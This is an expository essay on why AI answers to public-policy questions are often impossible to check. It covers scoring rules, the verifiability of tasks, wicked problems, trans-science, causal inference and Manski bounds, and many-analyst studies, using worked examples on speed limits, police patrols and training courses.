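# Societal questions on which AI answers cannot be checked

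## What it takes to check an answer

Governments and private citizens now put questions of public policy to AI systems, mostly large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce written answers. Users can often check these answers. A reference work can confirm the population of Lyon or the wording of a statute, but it can't show what unemployment would have been without last year's tax cut, whether a sea wall built now will still be high enough in 2080, or how much public money a state should spend to prevent one death. Some answers to such questions can never be checked, and others can be checked only long after someone has had to make a decision.

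A check is an observation or procedure that would give a different result for a right answer than for a wrong one. Much of what people call checking does not meet this definition. Counting the references in a policy memo does not check its conclusion if a mistaken memo would have just as many, and asking a model whether it is sure helps only if the model replies differently when it is wrong.

### Five conditions

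Whether it will rain at the airport tomorrow is an easy question to check. By midnight the rain gauge is wet or dry, the forecaster has no power over the weather, and nobody disputes the gauge. Harder questions lack one or more of the things that make this one easy:

1. Existence: somebody can make the deciding observation. Nobody can observe this year's unemployment rate in a version of the country that rejected the tax cut.
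2. Timing: the observation arrives while it can still inform the decision. Sea levels in 2080 will be measurable, but the engineers need a height for the wall now.
3. Separation: right and wrong answers lead to visibly different results. If two estimates of a flood risk predict the same next ten years, those ten years cannot tell them apart.
4. Independence: the result does not depend on the answer given. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it.
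5. Agreement: the people judging the answer accept the same standard. Two accountants can agree on what a hospital costs and still disagree about whether it is worth the money.

How well a check separates good answers from bad ones depends partly on the quality of the answers, as well as on the question. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports a test of 12 models released over three years. Each model made three attempts to reproduce one published experiment, and the author marked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when marked simply as pass or fail, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. The earliest attempts were so poor that there would have been almost nothing to grade, and an observer in 2023 could have mistaken the task for an uncheckable one. This is only one task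 and a handful of attempts, but it suggests that a question may be checkable even if today's answers to it all look equally bad.

### Scoring a probability

Many questions about the future call for a probability, and a single outcome cannot show a probability to be right or wrong. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, a dry day does not show that the forecast was wrong, because it also implied a 30% chance of no rain.

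A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome. Checking one requires a resolution, meaning the time when the question is officially answered and the rule that determines the answer. For a forecast of rain, the rule might be "at least one millimetre in the airport gauge by midnight". Checking also requires a scoring rule, a formula that grades the stated probability against what happened.

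The choice of formula matters because forecasters respond to it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave them no reason to state anything but their real estimate. In its usual modern form the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and there higher is better. (Some authors reverse its sign.)

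A forecast of 70% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The table compares it with three other statements the same forecaster might make. The "average" columns assume the event really has a 70% chance.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Brier, average | Log, event happens | Log, event does not | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
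| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Under both formulas, the honest 70% does best on average. Both are therefore proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best on average by stating the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper when the honest number is the only best choice, as it is here. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q, the average score for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q.

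Reasonable-looking formulas can fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between p and y. If the true chance were 70%, an honest forecaster would have an average penalty of 0.42, but could reduce it to 0.30 by claiming certainty.

A set of forecasts is calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecast good. Brier worked through ten real rain forecasts, made for occasions on three of which it rained. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones. Brier's original scale adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, and runs from 0 (best) to 2. The constant forecast scores 0.42 on it, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. The constant forecast lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration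 of the probabilities on particular outcomes. They hold that forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows.

Scoring rules are the best tool available for grading forecasts, but they need a lot of resolved questions. Suppose a class of events happens 60% of the time, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. The first forecaster's average advantage in Brier score is (0.1)², or 0.01 per question, but the difference on any one question varies by chance by about ten times that much. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 400 independent questions. Both forecasters must also answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery point out that some places and seasons are easier to predict than others, so a forecaster who answered different questions may have scored better because those questions were easier.

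Even with unlimited data, the choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster wins. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose ten events all happen, and one forecaster gave nine of them 100% and the last 1%, while a rival gave each one 65%. The first forecaster wins on the Brier score (an average of 0.098 against 0.123) but loses on the log score (a total of −4.6 against −4.3), which penalizes the one bad miss much more heavily. Public forecasting platforms use both rules, with the Brier score on Good Judgment Open and the log score on Metaculus. The data do not determine how bad a confident mistake is compared with a string of timid forecasts, so somebody has to decide.

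### Expensive to check and impossible to check

Discussions of AI often divide tasks into those that are easy to verify and those that are hard. Some hard tasks can be verified with enough money and time, but for others no amount of money would produce an observation that settles the answer.

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is mainly concerned with cost. Wei starts from the fact that solving and checking can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, though finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. The "verifier's law" states that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties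 that make a task verifiable in this sense:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- a checker can verify any given solution in a few seconds;
- it can verify many solutions at once;
- its verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- it can rank solutions by quality, beyond accepting or rejecting them.

These are conditions for a good training signal, and they are stricter than the conditions for a check. A clinical trial of the diet would be a good check, but it would be far too slow for a training process that needs verdicts in seconds. Developers call a training signal of this kind a verifiable reward when it is computed automatically. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for competition mathematics and a good set of test cases does for code. But somebody has to be able to write the key, and nobody can write one for the country that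 rejected the tax cut.

The law is plausible as a claim about which tasks AI systems master first, but the evidence for it is somewhat circular. Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Results on popular benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about other tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* makes a similar complaint about HCAST, a collection of software tasks for measuring AI systems. "Fuzzy" tasks, in which the goal is unclear or it is hard to tell whether it was reached, rarely make it into such collections because they are hard to grade.

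Cunningham (2023), in *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication*, distinguishes between internal and external properties of a message. Internal properties depend only on the message's content, such as whether a picture contains nudity or a joke is funny, while external properties depend on facts outside it, such as whether a claim is true or a particular person sent the message. In *LLM verification* (December 2025), Cunningham adds that the ground truth for internal properties is human judgement and checking them takes little effort, while the ground truth for external properties is in the world and checking them takes a lot. Cunningham also predicts that documents will come with checklists, filled in by language models, confirming for example that the factual claims are accurate and the argument is consistent.

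The distinction explains why a policy answer can pass every inspection of its text and still be wrong. A checklist can help catch a false citation or a contradiction in a memo on the tax cut, but it can't supply the missing unemployment rate. Checking by human judgement, however, is inexpensive only where people judge alike. Most raters will recognise nudity, but they won't agree on how much a government should spend to save a life. Hiring more raters would only measure that disagreement more precisely.

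Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the line between expensive and impossible a mathematical form. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) the part of it that the prompt removes. The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size. The shortfall has two parts:

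1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

Here δ_r comes from missing information that somebody could supply, and δ_u from matters such as taste, which have no fixed right answer. Suppose an output has 2 bits of uncertainty. The prompt removes 1.2, the missing facts would remove another 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 is taste. The ceiling is 0.6, and supplying all the facts can raise it only to 0.85. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both gaps are zero, ideally verifiable if only information is missing (as in medical diagnosis, where more tests can help), and unverifiable if any of the gap is subjective.

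This scheme handles cost and disagreement well, but it has no obvious place for questions such as what the unemployment rate would have been without the tax cut. Such a question has an objective answer, but the answer is impossible to check. It isn't in any database, so nobody can look it up and add it to the prompt.

### Whether a city should lower its speed limit

Real policy questions usually combine several of these troubles. Suppose that a city with a limit of 50 km/h has about 12 road deaths a year, and that a councillor asks an AI system whether to lower the limit to 30. The model says yes and estimates that the change will prevent three deaths a year. (All the figures here are invented.)

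The city lowers the limit, and nine people die on its roads the next year. This result fits the model's estimate but cannot confirm it, because the estimate compared deaths that year under the new limit with deaths that year under the old one, and only the first can be observed. Deaths might have fallen anyway because cars became safer or the winter was mild. They might also have fallen by chance. If deaths occur independently at an average of 12 a year, the yearly count typically differs from that average by three or four. Several more years of data would reduce the effect of chance, and a trial across many cities could estimate the average effect of lower limits, but neither would show how many people would have died in this city at 50 km/h.

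The council also has to vote before any of this evidence is available. Crash counts take years to accumulate, and effects such as people moving house or taking up cycling take longer to appear.

People's reactions to an answer can also affect whether it turns out to be true. If the model had predicted that drivers would ignore the new limit, and the council had published the prediction, the police might have proved it wrong by stepping up enforcement, or made it come true by giving up on enforcing the limit. Either way, the speeds recorded afterwards would partly result from the prediction they were supposed to test.

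Finally, deciding whether the limit "should" be lowered involves a trade-off. If the lower limit adds one minute to each of 200,000 daily car trips, drivers lose about 1.2 million hours a year, or roughly 400,000 hours for each death prevented. Some residents will think that preventing a death is clearly worth that much time and others will not, even if they agree on every number.

Parts of the question can be checked in the ordinary way. Speed measurements would answer "Will the average measured speed on main roads fall by at least 5 km/h within a year of the change?", so a model's probability for it can be given a Brier score. Such predictions are worth requesting because a bad miss on measured speeds would be a reason to doubt the estimate of lives saved. A good score would not show how many deaths the change prevented, and it would not settle the trade-off.

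The table below sorts the classes of question by the main condition that fails. A single policy question can fall into several rows.

| Class of question | Example | Condition that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a policy | How many deaths did the lower limit prevent? | Existence | The city can follow only one course |
| Distant forecast | How will residents travel in fifty years? | Timing | The council must decide before the outcome arrives |
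| Probability of a unique event | How likely is a catastrophe without precedent? | Separation | One outcome fits almost any stated probability |
| Forecast that changes its outcome | Will drivers obey the new limit? | Independence | Police and drivers react to the forecast |
| Value judgement | How much lost time is one life worth? | Agreement | Informed people apply different standards |
| Cost-benefit total | Do fifty years of benefits exceed the costs? | Agreement, often with existence and timing | The total depends on chosen prices for lives and for the future |
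| Wicked problem, a policy problem with no settled formulation and no final test of a solution | How should the city fix its traffic? | Agreement, often with existence | People differ on what the problem is, and each attempt changes the city |

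## Wicked problems: policy problems with no final test

The term "wicked problem", in the last row of the table, comes from town planning. In the 1950s and 1960s, American planners borrowed the methods of engineers and systems analysts, who define a problem, list the possible solutions and compute the best one. Horst Rittel, a professor of design at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to refine this approach before turning against it. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), Rittel and Melvin Webber, another Berkeley professor, argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail. Scholars have since cited the paper thousands of times.

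Rittel and Webber called the problems of engineers and most scientists "tame" because they have clear boundaries and people can agree on when they are solved. They called social problems, including nearly all public policy problems, "wicked", meaning tricky or vicious rather than immoral. *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (Head, 2022) says the protest movements of the time shaped this view. The protests had shown that Americans did not all want the same things, so planners could not assume a single public good and calculate how to reach it.

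### The ten properties

In Rittel and Webber's account, a wicked problem has ten properties:

1. It has no definitive formulation.
2. It has no stopping rule, so nothing in the problem shows when the work is finished.
3. Its solutions are good or bad, not true or false.
4. There is no immediate test of a solution and no ultimate one.
5. Every attempt counts, because planners cannot learn by harmless trial and error.
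6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
7. It is essentially unique.
8. It can be seen as a symptom of another problem.
9. It can be explained in several ways, and the choice of explanation determines the remedy.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

Several of these remove one of the five conditions of a check. Suppose that a city recorded 1,000 street robberies last year, and that its mayor asks an AI system what to do. The model recommends doubling police patrols in the worst districts. (These figures are invented too.)

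The model's advice assumes that the city has too few police. Other people might blame youth unemployment, a new drug market or dark streets, and recommend jobs, treatment or street lighting. If the economy improves the next year and robberies fall by 10%, the patrols and the jobs explain the fall equally well. The rival explanations in the ninth property therefore remove separation. The police count may even rise when robberies fall. Suppose the police had been recording only half of the city's 2,000 robberies. The patrols cut the true number to 1,600, but officers on the street now hear about 70% of them, so the recorded number rises from 1,000 to 1,120 and good advice looks like a failure. A survey of victims could correct the count, but it could not show which explanation was right.

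Wicked problems also lack a stopping rule, which makes success similarly hard to check. A sudoku is finished when every square is correctly filled, but no number of robberies marks the problem of street crime as solved. The city will stop adding patrols when the money or the mayor's term runs out. That would happen under a good plan or a bad one, so the end of the work is not evidence of success. Somebody could set a target of 800 robberies, but people who would have chosen 400 could reject it, so they might still disagree about whether the plan had worked.

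People may also disagree about whether a solution worked, because solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false. A shopkeeper and a teenager may both accept every figure in the police report, but the shopkeeper may call the patrols a success because robberies fell, while the teenager, whom officers searched nine times, calls them a failure.

The fourth property is that a policy's consequences have no end date, so the date evaluators pick for judging it could decide the result. Patrols might prevent 400 robberies in their first year but also leave 300 teenagers with criminal records that make it harder to find work. The policy may look good after one year but not after ten. After thirty, the shops that opened on the safer streets may have changed the balance again. The evidence for a direct comparison doesn't exist either, because nobody can observe the same city without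 the patrols.

The fifth and seventh properties rule out the usual substitutes for that missing observation. The city can cancel the patrols, but it cannot easily restore the trust of people who resented them, so a second plan would start under different conditions. If every city's crime problem is unique, other cities' experience cannot supply the missing observation either, and nobody can collect the many similar questions needed for scoring. Rittel and Webber overstate this point, because uniqueness prevents a comparison only when the cases differ in ways that change the effect. Every patient is unique too, yet doctors can learn from clinical trials which drug works better on average.

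The first of the other properties matters most here, because how a problem is formulated determines what would count as a check. Head gives the example of city traffic. If the problem is collisions, planners may propose speed limits and separate bike paths. If it is congestion, they may propose better signals or new freeways, and if it is a shortage of public transport, they may propose subsidies for buses and trains. An AI system asked how to fix the traffic has to choose one of these formulations before it can answer. Unless the answer makes that choice explicit, a council may check the effect on congestion when residents were worried about collisions.

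### Checking one piece of the problem

The first published account of wicked problems criticised the habit of breaking off a piece that somebody can check, such as the measured speeds in the earlier example of the speed limit. The account was *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), an editorial in the journal *Management Science* by West Churchman, the systems theorist who had organised the Berkeley seminar where Rittel proposed the term. Churchman credited Rittel with the idea and used it to criticise operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations. He objected that its practitioners solved the part of a problem they could and left the rest to a manager. As a result, he wrote, "the wicked problem no longer shows its teeth before it bites", meaning that the problem could still do harm but no longer gave warning.

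Churchman concluded from this that anyone who tries to tame part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, is morally wrong. He doubted that it would be enough for an analyst to tell the manager exactly which part remains unsolved, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection still give the impression that most of the problem has been dealt with. Similarly, a mayor might take an AI system's excellent Brier score for predicting arrests as a reason to trust its judgement on whether the patrols were worth having.

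Taken literally, the principle would forbid counting robberies until someone had settled what a just city is. Churchman admitted that many management scientists would find the principle ridiculous, and ended by asking whether informing the manager means protecting oneself legally or reaching a shared understanding of what remains untamed. The worry about misleading impressions is better founded than the ban. It is a reason to present the unchecked parts of an answer as prominently as the checked ones, but not to leave checkable parts unchecked.

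Rittel and Webber said less about what should replace expert planning. Head reports that their students and colleagues understood the remedy to be "argumentation", meaning open debate among the people a policy affects. Debate can expose an assumption, such as the belief that street crime comes from a lack of police, but it is not a check in the sense used here, because the participants can all agree on a plan that then fails. Churchman's editorial lists creating "an aura of good feeling or consensus" among the ways people try to tame a wicked problem.

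### Eight billion mice

Five years after Churchman's editorial, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg described a similar limit within natural science. In *Science and Trans-Science*, Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". Scientists can state these questions of fact precisely, but no feasible study would settle them.

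One example is the effect of low doses of radiation. Regulators at the time accepted a yearly dose of about 150 millirems for members of the public. Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays, roughly 30,000 millirems, doubles the rate of mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the permitted dose, which is 1/200 of that, should raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that an experiment to detect this increase directly would need about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at the 60% level.

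The numbers are so large because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as big takes four times as many animals to detect. Weinberg considered raising the dose about 30-fold, to imitate what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years, and estimated that this would still take about 10 million mice. This fits the rule, since 8 billion divided by 30² is roughly 9 million. Researchers would then still have to extrapolate the result from mice to people.

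Without the giant experiment, scientists have to extend a curve from high doses to low ones, and the answer depends on the curve's shape. If the effect grows with the square of the dose instead of in proportion to it, and 30 roentgens still doubles the mutation rate, the increase at the permitted dose would be (1/200)², or 0.0025%. This is 200 times smaller than the increase a proportional curve gives, although the two curves agree at 30 roentgens. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence for a quadratic curve but considered it suggestive, not definitive. He also pointed out that a finite experiment can never prove a substance completely harmless, because the effect might be too small to detect.

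Weinberg's category is broader than this example. It includes questions that are too expensive to answer, questions about people, whose behaviour varies too much to predict individually, and questions of value, such as which branch of science deserves more money. Weinberg kept these three kinds apart, and he also separated the scientific and trans-scientific parts of single controversies. Science can establish that a catastrophe would follow if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped and nothing else intervened. But whether all the rods could ever fail together is trans-scientific, and qualified experts disagreed about it. In a dispute about supersonic airliners, Weinberg left the final decision on whether to go ahead to politics, because it depended on what else the country wanted to do with the money.

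Scientists settle the scientific part by experiment and mutual criticism. For the trans-scientific part, Weinberg favoured formal hearings in which opposing experts face cross-examination, partly because this can force them to admit where their knowledge ends. In the quarrel over low-level radiation, neither side had been willing to say that the question could not be resolved. Engineers eventually made the question less important by designing reactors that released a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, though nobody had found out how the old limit would have affected people.

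### Objections to the label

Rittel and Webber did not say how many of the ten properties a problem must have, or how fully it must have them. The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, complain that the criteria are vague enough to include every social problem on one reading and almost none on another. A strict reader could deny that street crime is wicked, for example, since surveys can count robberies and a city can cancel its patrols. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept altogether. They argue that policy scholars had better ways of describing public problems before 1973, and prefer to speak of degrees of "problematicity".

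Others keep the word "wicked" but treat wickedness as a matter of degree. In *Wicked and less wicked problems*, Alford and Head (2017) sort problems into a grid of nine cells, which the Australia and New Zealand School of Government describes in its own *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021). One axis is whether decision-makers know both the problem and its solution, only the problem, or neither. The other is whether the people involved share knowledge and interests, hold scattered knowledge but broadly agree, or are divided on both. Alford and Head object that the older, all-or-nothing view treats a problem as one intractable mass, so nobody knows where to begin. They also think that "solving" such problems is an impossible standard, and propose judging policies by progress.

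That proposal makes some checks possible again, because people need to agree on less. Residents who want a target of 800 robberies and residents who want 400 can still agree that 900 is better than 1,000. They may disagree when robberies fall and police searches rise, because they then have to decide how many searches one prevented robbery is worth.

The most damaging objection, made by Arrhenius and Roussos, is that Rittel and Webber compared policy with a simplified picture of engineering and ignored what social scientists could already do, let alone what they have done since. Arrhenius and Roussos cite the work of Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, economists who shared a Nobel prize in 2019 for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. A city could apply the same method to patrols by choosing 40 of its 80 districts at random, doubling patrols there and comparing the two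 groups. An improving economy would affect both groups, so the comparison could separate its effect from that of the patrols, provided that robbers did not move to neighbouring districts. The claim that a scientific basis for social policy is "bound to fail" is therefore wrong, at least for this part of the mayor's question.

The best reply is that the experiment would estimate how many robberies the patrols prevented, but would not show how many searches that was worth or when the city had done enough. Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, examined climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, three disputes in which science is central, and concluded that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve wicked problems. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts* offers a related defence,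 that "wicked" and "tame" are different types of difficulty and not two ends of one scale. On that view, even a quarrel over a park bench can be wicked, and an enormous calculation can be tame. This reply supports the claim that research can answer many parts of a policy question but cannot by itself supply an agreed standard of success, which is narrower than the claim Rittel and Webber made.

### Three troubles under one name

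The theory explains why people can study a policy thoroughly and still disagree about it, and why a well-researched answer can address the wrong problem. But it treats missing evidence, disagreement over values and irreversibility as one condition, when each can occur without the others.

With Weinberg's mice, only evidence is missing. Everyone wants to know the same number, and regulators can lower the permitted dose later if it turns out to be too high. Suppose instead that a town closes its main street to cars on Sundays for a summer and measures the traffic, the noise and the shops' takings. Residents may accept all the measurements and still disagree about whether to continue, though they could reverse the decision in a week. When a crew demolishes the wrong house, it learns of its mistake the same day and nobody defends the result, but no one can undo the demolition.

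These cases need different remedies. More measurement would help determine the mutation rate in mice, but it would do little to decide what happens to the Sunday street, which a vote could settle. The demolition crew needed to check the address beforehand, because no later check could help. The mayor's question about patrols involves all three problems, and calling it wicked does not show which of them is delaying the decision.

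Later researchers have separated some of these features. *A framework for mission oriented innovation policy* distinguishes contestation, complexity and uncertainty, and applies them separately to problems and solutions, since people can agree on a problem but disagree about the solution. A review by Lazo, Kerstens and Greco, summarised in ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), uses two dimensions: the complexity of the system and the divergence among the people involved. Allocating hospital resources to COVID-19 patients had a fairly clear aim but many interacting parts, so it called for modelling. Rules on remote work during the pandemic involved a simpler system but sharper conflicts of interest, so they called for negotiation.

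Neither scheme treats irreversibility as a separate dimension. Lazo and colleagues include path dependence, the way earlier choices restrict later ones, under the complexity of the system. But demolishing a house, which cannot be undone, is not complex and is usually not contested, so an adviser who looked only at those two dimensions would class it as an easy decision.

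## Policy effects and the outcome that was never observed

Any claim about what the mayor's extra patrols achieved depends on how many robberies there would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Statisticians have a notation for such missing numbers that helps show which parts of the claim come from data and which come from assumptions.

### Potential outcomes

*8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a chapter section from an online statistics textbook, gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new kind of surgery. These are her two potential outcomes, so the effect of the surgery on her is a loss of three years. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four years but never learn that the surgery would have shortened her life.

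Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put this in general form, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Let u be a unit, such as a patient, a district or a country. Y_t(u) is its outcome under a treatment t, and Y_c(u) is its outcome under an alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Nobody can observe both terms for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

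The formula also shows that an effect is always relative to an alternative. "Did the mask mandate save lives?" has one answer if the government would otherwise have done nothing and another if it would have recommended masks without requiring them. An AI system that answers without naming the alternative has not made a definite claim.

Holland described two ways around the problem, and both rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that a unit will respond the same way each time and that one trial doesn't affect the next. Laboratory scientists often assume this, and it is why flicking a light switch on and off seems to show what the switch does. The second is to assume that two samples are similar enough for one to stand in for the other, which scientists may try to ensure by preparing them carefully. Governments can rarely rely on either assumption, because a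 policy changes the place that tries it and no two places are alike.

The other way is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each unit. The average effect is the average outcome if every unit had the treatment minus the average outcome if none did. Treated units can provide information about the first average and untreated units about the second, but only if the two groups are comparable.

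Suppose the mayor's city has 80 districts and 2,000 robberies a year. Without extra patrols, the 40 worst districts would have 35 robberies each and the other 40 would have 15. Doubling the patrols prevents five robberies in any district. If the police chief sends the patrols to the worst districts, those districts will record 30 robberies each and the others 15. The patrols prevented 200 robberies, but a simple comparison suggests that they added 15 per district. When the effect is the same everywhere, as here, Holland's algebra splits the observed difference into two parts:

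observed difference = effect + difference the groups would have had anyway

In this case, 15 = −5 + 20. The city's records contain the 15 but not the other two numbers.

Choosing the 40 districts at random, as in the field experiment described earlier, solves this problem on average. The expected number of robberies is then 20 with the patrols and 25 without, and the difference is the true effect of −5. Any single draw will be somewhat unbalanced, but the imbalance tends to shrink as the number of districts grows.

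The result is only an average. Patrols that prevented ten robberies in each of 40 districts and none in the other 40 would give the same −5. Holland warned that if the effects vary a lot, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. Researchers can compare types of district, but they have to guess which differences matter.

Researchers often cannot calculate an average effect for a national policy adopted once, because the country is the only unit. Even if a government tossed a coin to decide whether to join a currency union, it would see just one outcome. Governments can introduce some national programmes first in regions chosen by lot, which lets researchers compare regions with and without the programme. But a partial trial may not show what the full policy would do. A training course might help 500 people find work partly by letting them beat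 other applicants to the same jobs, and that advantage would disappear if every applicant took the course.

### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski studied how much the data alone can show about a treatment's effect when nobody knows why some people got the treatment and others did not. His *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) gives a range for the effect instead of a single estimate.

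In a hypothetical group of 1,000 unemployed people, half took a training course. Of the 500 who took it, 300 (60%) found a job, compared with 250 (50%) of the 500 who did not. Concluding that the course raises the chance of a job by 10 percentage points assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike.

Without that assumption, the analyst has to allow for every possible value of the missing outcomes. If all 1,000 people had taken the course, the 300 successes among the actual trainees would stand, and anywhere from none to all of the other 500 might have found jobs. The success rate would therefore have been between 30% and 80%. If nobody had taken the course, the 250 successes among the untrained would stand, and again the other 500 could have gone either way, so the rate would have been between 25% and 75%. The effect is lowest if the course did as badly as possible and its absence would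 have been as good as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

- lowest: 30 − 75 = −45 points
- highest: 80 − 25 = +55 points

The course might have done great harm or great good. Without data, its effect could have been anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. The data halve that range, but when the outcome is either success or failure, the remaining range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. A survey of a million people would not narrow it, because each person adds one observed outcome and one missing one.

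Assumptions can narrow the range. If the course never prevents anyone from finding a job, its effect cannot be negative, and the range becomes 0 to +55 points. Suppose also that the people who took the course were more employable, so that they would have done at least as well as the others if both groups had taken it or if neither had. Then the untrained would have had a success rate of at most 60% with the course, and the trainees at least 50% without it. Together, the two assumptions give a range of 0 to +10 points.

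Neither assumption comes from the data. The course might have kept some people from looking for work, and the job centre might have sent its least employable clients. An AI system that reports a 10-point effect has therefore assumed something about the missing outcomes, even if it doesn't say so. A reader can't check that assumption against the records, but can ask what it was and how much the estimate would change under a different one.

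### How far analysts disagree

Researchers can occasionally test non-experimental methods of estimating a policy's effect against an experiment on the same policy. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). An American programme in the 1970s had given temporary jobs to people with severe difficulty finding work, such as former prisoners and people who had left school early, choosing participants by lot. The experiment showed that the programme raised men's yearly earnings by a little under $900.

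LaLonde then set aside the experiment's control group and compared the participants with men from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have to. In one comparison, the participants earned over $15,000 a year less than the surveyed men. Adjusting for age, schooling and race only halved the gap. Some more elaborate models came close to the experimental result, but others that passed the usual statistical tests were wrong, so a researcher without the experiment could not have known which were right.

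The methods looked better in later work, but not consistently. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba matched participants with similar men from the surveys and came close to the experimental result for part of the sample. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd then found that this success depended heavily on which men the analysis included.

Most policy questions have no experiment to check answers against. Researchers can still find out whether competent analysts reach the same answer, and the results have not been encouraging. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team received figures on immigration and the same survey data, which covered 31 mostly rich countries in up to five survey years between 1985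 and 2016. The surveys asked whether government should be responsible for things like pensions, health care and jobs. To remove the incentive to find a striking result, the organisers promised all the researchers authorship whatever they found. They also required each team to submit its plan before running its analysis.

The 71 teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. Slightly more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams' verbal conclusions were also divided. There were 89 of these, because some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, the share of immigrants in the population and the yearly change in that share. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 conclusions and supported it in 23, and in 12 they judged that the data could not test it.

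Breznau and colleagues looked for the causes of the disagreement. They recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use, and also measured the researchers' expertise and opinions. These factors and the conditions the organisers had assigned explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. The rest apparently came from combinations of small decisions, many of which the researchers might not have seen as decisions.

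Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had not really tested one hypothesis. They had two main measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, and could compare different countries or the same country over time. Engzell was not surprised that different questions had different answers. Most of the estimates were close to zero, in line with the published study that the teams had started by reproducing, and much of the variation lay between estimates by the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it.

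Both points can be right. Engzell's objection weakens the claim that experts given a precise question will reach randomly scattered answers. But a minister who asks whether immigration undermines the welfare state has not asked a precise question either. Someone has to make the question precise, and the experiment suggests that the answer can depend on who does.

Researchers then disagreed about why the teams' results differed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates. Before the analysis, the organisers had asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Of the estimates from teams that favoured tougher laws, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of those from teams that favoured immigration. Borjas and Breznau attributed about two-thirds of the difference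 between these groups to five choices in the design of the analysis. They argued that opinions affect results through such choices, and that the original study had missed the pattern because it held them constant.

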